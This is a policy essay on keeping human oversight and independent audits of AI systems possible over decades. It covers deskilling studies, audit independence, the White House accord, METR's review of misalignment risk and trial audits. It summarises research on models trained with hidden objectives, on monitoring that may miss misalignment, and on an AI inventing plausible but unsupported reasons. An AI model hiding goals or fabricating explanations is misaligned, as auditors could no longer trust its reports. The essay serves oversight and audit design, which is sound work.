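There is less evidence about what knowledge management has achieved. The IAEA runs courses, sends expert teams to organisations and provides a questionnaire they can use to rate their own programmes. Course counts and self-ratings show that people are taking part, but not whether plants lose less knowledge as a result. Accident rates are little help either, because serious accidents are rare and have many causes.

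In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) warn that AI might deskill nuclear researchers and regulators as well as reactor operators. They want independent overseers to build their own pool of people who understand both nuclear engineering and AI, partly to avoid depending on the industry they regulate. Nobody has properly documented where such people work now or how many more are needed.

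The retirement scores would be easy to apply to AI, but technical skills would need refreshing more often because AI models change much faster than reactors. The benefits system's auditors would need to keep up with new models while remembering how to examine the old ones.

### Do skills fade when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

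Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors may have been busier, since the study covers 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the original rate without it. That might mean AI made up for part of a real loss of skill, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have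 become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

A study of pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Overseeing an AI system depends mostly on thinking skills like these.

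Over a generation, a bigger problem may be that people never acquire some skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code. The experiment measured learning from a single short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

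The design of the tool also seems to affect learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 secondary school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse in an exam without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

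These studies support some concern about relying on AI, but they lasted months at most, and none tested people who oversee a benefits system. The authority could collect better evidence by having its caseworkers judge the same type of test claims every year without AI.

### What "capacity dissolution" adds

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) uses a hypothetical AI as a stress test. The AI carries out every task perfectly once people have specified it, but has no authority to choose the goals or answer for the result. Ordinary worries about deskilling would then lose much of their force, since nobody would need a caseworker to catch errors.

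People would still need five capacities: to set goals, to give reasons, to contest decisions, to refuse or revise the arrangement, and to take part in the practices where they learn all this. Yao uses "capacity dissolution" for the erosion of these capacities, in which an organisation keeps producing good decisions while the people around it lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. This can happen even if a few specialists keep their skills and a formal appeal process exists, because each person assumes somebody else still understands the work.

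At the benefits authority, the problem might appear only when the law changed. For ten years, caseworkers might sign recommendations that correctly applied the rule on recent medical evidence. If a court then gave "recent" a new meaning, the authority would need people who understood the rule's purpose, and it might have none.

Yao accepts that this argument could be used to defend any old routine, since staff can always say that tedious work teaches them something, and does not treat difficulty as valuable in itself. A practice is worth keeping only if it gives people a real opportunity to exercise a capacity that matters. The organisation should redesign such practices to remove the unnecessary burden while keeping that opportunity, and AI should take over the rest. Preserving capacity matters most when the system affects something important, people treat its output as evidence of human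 judgement, and those affected need a way to obtain reasons or change the result. The benefits system meets all three conditions.

Caseworkers learn very little by copying a claimant's address from a form, so the authority can automate that completely. They learn more by deciding whether medical evidence supports a claim, so the authority could have them reach their own decision on one claim in 50 before they see the recommendation. That would be 6,000 claims a year, or 30 each for 200 caseworkers. At half an hour per claim, it would take 3,000 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Claimants would lose nothing, because the caseworker would still see the recommendation before making the final decision, and auditors could use the disagreements to decide where to look.

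This answers the objection fairly well in principle, but someone must still decide which practices matter. Managers who want savings will tend to dismiss as useless routine some practices that long-serving staff consider essential experience. Yao suggests a short "capacity impact statement" that records which practice is changing, what capacity it developed, who needs that capacity, how the new arrangement preserves it and what would trigger a review. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no data, so nobody yet knows whether such statements would work better than other paperwork.

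AI may also help people keep these capacities, as the mathematics tutor that gave hints did. By 2048 it will probably be very good at explaining old software. But if people cannot assess an explanation, it is only another output they have to trust. Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, along with about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, distinguish knowing such a result from understanding it, and argue for keeping human mathematical traditions alive for later generations even if progress no longer depends on people. The case for human overseers is more practical, because a court has to give the woman reasons she can challenge.

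### Learning judgement from old decisions

Discussing cases seems to improve moral reasoning more than lectures do. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies that used a test in which people rank the considerations relevant to a dilemma. Programmes based on discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, while ordinary academic courses raised them by about 0.1. The test measures reasoning on paper, and someone who scores well may still approve a bad system under pressure from a minister.

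Archived decisions would make good dilemmas because they include real constraints and real disagreement. One session could use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, because it suspected fraud. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. The session might run as follows:

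1. Students read the file as it stood just before the memo, including the grounds for suspicion and the parents' complaints. Each writes a recommendation and says how confident they are.
2. They read the memo, revise their recommendation if they wish, and name the fact or argument that changed their mind.
3. Half the class defends the managers as well as it can, for example by arguing that compensation would set a costly precedent.
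4. The teacher reveals what happened next.
5. Students list the records they would need to judge the managers fairly, and check which of them exist.

Withholding the outcome until the fourth step matters because the flaws in a bad decision look obvious once everyone knows the result. The final step teaches future officials what to write down about their own decisions.

A full course would also need decisions that turned out well and some that people still dispute, or students might learn only to suspect every use of AI. For the exam, students could write a judgement on an unfamiliar file before and after the course, and markers could score the reasoning without knowing when each was written. The markers should not reward a particular conclusion, or the course would pass on the opinions of 2028 instead of the ability to reconsider them. The authority would have to remove identifying details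 from the files, which may be difficult for a case that was in the news.

### Is education the most stable way to renew oversight?

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* argues for teaching people to judge AI systems because good judgement stays useful when the technology changes, while rules and technical audits need constant revision. The argument has some merit, since someone who learned in 2028 to ask who benefits from a decision and what evidence supports it could ask the same questions in 2048. Education also takes place in thousands of schools and workplaces, so closing one does limited damage.

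But the paper is theoretical, and a way to measure the capacity it describes is still being developed. Courses also change, often for the same political reasons as laws. In 2014, England replaced the compulsory school subject of information and communication technology with computing. The EU's staff training duty lasted less than 18 months in its original form, far less time than the UK's Public Records Act has lasted.

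Specialist courses are especially exposed to changes in demand. American universities awarded about 120 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 2001, but more than 400 in 2010, after interest in nuclear power revived. The recovery shows that a field that has shrunk can grow again if it still has some teachers. It might have been much harder if the universities had closed every department in the 1990s.

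Teaching people to oversee AI is too new for any study to have followed its students for decades. An audit office could start such a study cheaply by randomly assigning half of its new recruits to a course based on archived cases and giving the rest its usual training. It would then ask both groups to reconstruct unfamiliar old decisions after one, five and ten years. If the first recruits started in 2028, the office would have their ten-year results in 2038, in time to change how it trains the people who will handle the woman's case.

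## Keeping independent audits possible for decades

Trained auditors can examine the benefits system in 2048 only if other people have maintained everything else an independent audit needs: a standard to judge the system by, access to the system, money, publication of the results, and the power to require changes. Each of these can lapse after the original auditors leave.

### The parts of an audit

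Auditors need a written standard because nobody can test a claim that the system "works well". In 2028, the authority might require that the system recommend rejection for no more than 5% of valid claims. Auditors in 2048 would need the dated text, because they should judge the 2029 decision by the standard in force in 2029 and the current system by the current one. A published standard is much more likely to survive than a secret one, because libraries, lawyers and competing firms keep copies. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced AI models before release, and would share the details only with selected companies.

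Auditors' access includes the rights to see logs, run the model and question staff. These rights will probably last longest if a statute gives them to an office and every supplier's contract repeats them. GAO's dispute over DOGE's records showed that auditors may get nothing even when they have a legal right to access, so the authority being audited should also deposit its evidence where auditors can get it without asking it.

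Examiners have to understand both how models behave and how to check an organisation's controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that neither skill automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system, and recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might benefit from such rules. The rules would still help successors, because auditors who expect a review have to write down their methods.

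The money for audits should come from someone who gains nothing from a favourable result. A levy of €1 per claim would raise €300,000 a year from the benefits system, enough for perhaps three specialists, and would continue as long as the system processed claims. The audit office would have to save some of it to answer people who ask about old decisions after the authority switches the system off.

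Publishing an audit report puts copies beyond the control of the audited organization. The report should state what the auditors left out, or later readers may mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. Auditors should also keep their working papers so that a successor can repeat the work. American rules require auditors of listed companies to keep theirs for seven years, so papers from a 2029 audit could be gone by 2037.

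The power to require change is probably the easiest part to lose, since using it annoys people. One protection would be a rule that the authority loses permission to use the system if it has not answered every finding within 90 days, unless the audit office extends that permission.

These parts also have to be put in place in a sensible order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US federal framework because its third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. For example, if a company hires an auditor before anyone has written the standard, the auditor has nothing to audit against.

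### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If the requirement survives and covers the developer that rents its model to the benefits authority, about twenty annual reports should exist by 2048, and a reader could trace when a problem first appeared. However, the audits will examine the developer, not how an authority uses its model to assess claims. The requirement also may not last, since New York's legislature dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act before it took effect.

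The federal government has relied on a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
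- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them

Outsiders would carry out the audits, but the companies' own boards would receive the results. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The signatories left room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

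Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have had a board committee review their compliance. The auditors may thus start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the boards may complete their reviews before any audit is done. A company might also ask its new auditor to help write the missing standards, which would create the conflict Desai warns about, in which a firm assesses controls it helped design.

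Earlier pledges give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights. Some companies may have kept promises without disclosing it, so actual compliance may be higher. But undisclosed work will be of little use to an auditor in 2048 unless the company archived it.

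### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
| Accounts of a US listed company | Independent directors on the board's audit committee | The company | The audit committee |
| Review by an outside research group | The group and the company agree on it | Often the group's donors | The company, by withdrawing access |
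| GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints its head for 15 years | Congress | Congress can remove the head, for reasons set by law |

Illinois's audits will probably resemble company audits, with each developer choosing and paying a private firm. The collapse of Enron, an energy company, in 2001 showed the weakness of that arrangement. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and Andersen's staff later destroyed Enron documents. In 2002 Congress gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, created a public board to inspect audit firms, and required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit every five years.

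The best evidence that these arrangements affect what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

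The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than a language model's behaviour. That probably makes independence more important for AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client has more room for judgement.

For the benefits system, the audit office could assign firms from an approved pool, pay them from the levy and replace them regularly. EU law already makes listed companies and banks change their audit firm after ten years, or up to twenty if their country allows an extension. Some experience is lost with each change, but it also shows whether another firm can understand the old firm's files.

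### What METR could and could not conclude

A recent review shows how much outsiders can do with a developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions.

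METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Auditors should therefore write down what would make their findings out of date. Otherwise, an official in 2030 could cite METR's agreement in support of a model that METR never saw.

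Examples withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If only the public version survived until 2048, readers would think better of the monitoring than the reviewers did. An archive would need to hold the full report and the reviewers' notes under seal. If the five-year rule in California and New York were the only one that applied to the withheld parts, Anthropic could delete them in 2031.

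Anthropic cooperated with a review whose published verdict was partly unfavourable, which many companies would not allow. But a reviewer who depends on an invitation cannot require new management to offer one.

### Whether the methods will still work

Auditors may keep all their legal rights and still find that their methods no longer work on new models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on a literature review, its researchers' own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. It concludes that current techniques largely work well for today's systems, but rely on features of those systems that are likely to erode. Newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. Some of the loss could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these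 features.

The experts disagreed on several points, including how much to rely on current tests. Interviews also cannot establish how soon any of this will happen. The institute recommends that developers preserve the methods that work now, measure the risk of losing them and invest in alternatives.

An audit office could itself run the same test every year on an unchanged archived model, much as a laboratory checks its scales against a known weight. A different result would point to a change in the test or the equipment. To find out whether the test works on a new model, a separate team could give a copy of that model a known fault and see whether the auditors find it.

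In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth team did not, and it could only send the model questions, while the others also had its weights and training data. Four teams are too few to settle how much access auditors need, but the result suggests that an audit office should ask for more than the ability to question a model.

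### A trial audit from the archive

The simplest way to learn whether people could audit an old system is to have them try. Suppose in 2036 the audit office picks three employees who never worked on the benefits system and gives them ten working days with the archive. They may ask the original staff questions but must log each one, because each question reveals something missing from the record.

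| Task | What the team receives | How it passes | What a failure could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the version used in March 2029 | The archive's guide, files, hashes and keys, and rented processors | The hashes match, and within five days the system answers 300 stored test claims closely enough to the original | Damaged files, missing software, lost keys or a poor guide |
| Repeat the error test recorded for that version | 1,000 test claims, the method and the original result | The error rate is within two percentage points of the original | The wrong model version, or undocumented steps in the test |
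| Explain one decision | A claim number and a date | The explanation matches a sealed answer on what the system recommended, which evidence and rule it used, and who signed | Logs that nobody can connect, unexplained codes or an unclear chain of authority |

The two-point margin allows for chance. If the original error rate was 5%, two independent samples of 1,000 claims would differ by less than about 1.9 points 95% of the time. Rerunning identical claims should produce a smaller difference, so a difference of more than two points deserves an explanation.

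The third task needs a sealed answer because a wrong explanation can sound convincing. Each year, while the people who ran the system are still available, the authority could choose 50 decisions at random, write a full account of each and deposit it with the archive. It should choose them after caseworkers have decided the claims, so that nobody keeps unusually good logs for them. The audit office could also give the team one case with a crucial document removed, where the right answer is that nobody can fully explain the decision.

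Checking one decision can reveal an obvious break in the records, but estimating how often they fail requires checking more. If the authority could explain 80% of its decisions, one random case would pass 80% of the time, while twenty random cases would all pass only about 1% of the time. A sensible office would start with one case and add more once the team could restore the system reliably.

The trial would be fairly cheap. It would take 30 days of staff time and $14,400 to rent 20 processors for ten days at $3 an hour each.

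Computer companies have learned to test recovery because untested backups often fail. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company then discovered that its regular backups had been failing, partly because the backup program was the wrong version, and that the emails meant to warn staff had not arrived. It restored the database from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. American nuclear plants practice for emergencies on a schedule, with a full exercise every two years that federal officials evaluate.

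In a test closer to an audit, the journal *ReScience C* challenged researchers in 2019 to rerun the code from papers they had published at least ten years earlier. According to Perkel (2020) in *Nature*, 35 people entered and proposed 43 papers, of which 28 led to a finished report. These were volunteers working on their own code, so strangers would probably do worse.

Physicists in Germany also revived data from JADE, an experiment that ran in Hamburg from 1979 to 1986, and used it for new research more than a decade later. One of them, Siegfried Bethke, had worked on the experiment. In 2017 physicists from outside CMS, a large experiment at CERN, published research using its public data, with some advice from people who knew the CMS software. Neither group met the trial audit's condition of working from the archive alone.

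Even a team that met it could miss evidence that nobody recorded. An authority that knew the date and likely cases could also rehearse. The audit office should therefore choose the version and the decision, and announce them only when the ten days begin.

### Using AI to read the old records

By 2048 an AI system could probably read every surviving instruction, email and change note about the benefits system in a few hours. Suppose nobody remembers what status code 7 meant. After examining half of the files, the AI might notice that a letter to an investigator followed every use of the code, and propose that it meant "refer to an investigator". The auditors could then check the proposal against the other half. This kind of lost context would be easy to recover, because auditors can test the answer against the records.

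It is harder to check why someone did something. If no record explains the 90-day limit on medical evidence, an AI system may still produce a plausible reason, and a tired auditor may copy it into the report. The office could require the AI to cite a record for each statement or label it a guess. The trial case with the missing document would test whether the AI, like the staff, reports when it cannot find an answer.

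Relying on AI in this way gives the office another system to audit, and that system might come from the developer whose old model is under examination. Using two AI systems from different developers would help, but less than it seems. If each misread 5% of records and their errors were independent, both would misread the same record 0.25% of the time. If half of each system's errors came from a shared cause, such as similar training data, the figure would be about 2.6%. The office should keep a copy of any AI it uses, along with its questions and the AI's answers, so that a later auditor can check the work.

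AI could also train new auditors by producing thousands of faulty practice files and explaining any faults the trainees miss. Trainees would still need real cases, because the practice files would contain only the kinds of faults the AI can invent. Holding every third trial audit without AI would show whether the staff could manage on their own and how much longer they would take.

### Proofs that later people can check

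A machine-checkable proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a simple program, called a proof checker, can confirm each one. Whoever runs the checker in 2048 does not have to trust the person or the AI that wrote the proof in 2028. The authority could, for example, prove that its program never rejects a claim without a caseworker's signature, which testing a sample of claims could not establish.

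Such proofs used to be very expensive. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, the core program of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work on about 8,700 lines of code. AI now writes long proofs quickly, so an authority could reasonably ask for them in an ordinary contract.

Proofs also need maintenance. The Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection that began in 2004, updates its entries when a new version of Isabelle, its proof checker, would otherwise reject them. An archive that leaves a proof untouched should keep the matching version of the checker and a way to run it.

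Unlike a hash alone, another kind of proof could show which model made a recommendation. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) presents a method for proving, in under 15 minutes, that a model with 13 billion parameters computed an output correctly, without revealing its weights. At 15 minutes per claim, the benefits system would need 75,000 hours of computing a year, or about nine machines running constantly, and more for larger models.

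These proofs and hashes depend on cryptography, which can weaken over time. The Jerusalem Post reported that in December 2026 the White House's AI task force and the accord's signatories repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic security. A record that has to convince a court in 2048 also needs protection against slower threats. The archive should calculate new hashes with a stronger method while people still trust the old ones.

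A proof covers only the statement somebody chose to prove, and it relies on assumptions. The seL4 team assumed the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, worked correctly. For the language model itself, nobody knows how to turn "treats disabled claimants fairly" into a precise statement that captures what people mean by it. The authority could prove that a caseworker signed every rejection, but not that the caseworker had read the claim.
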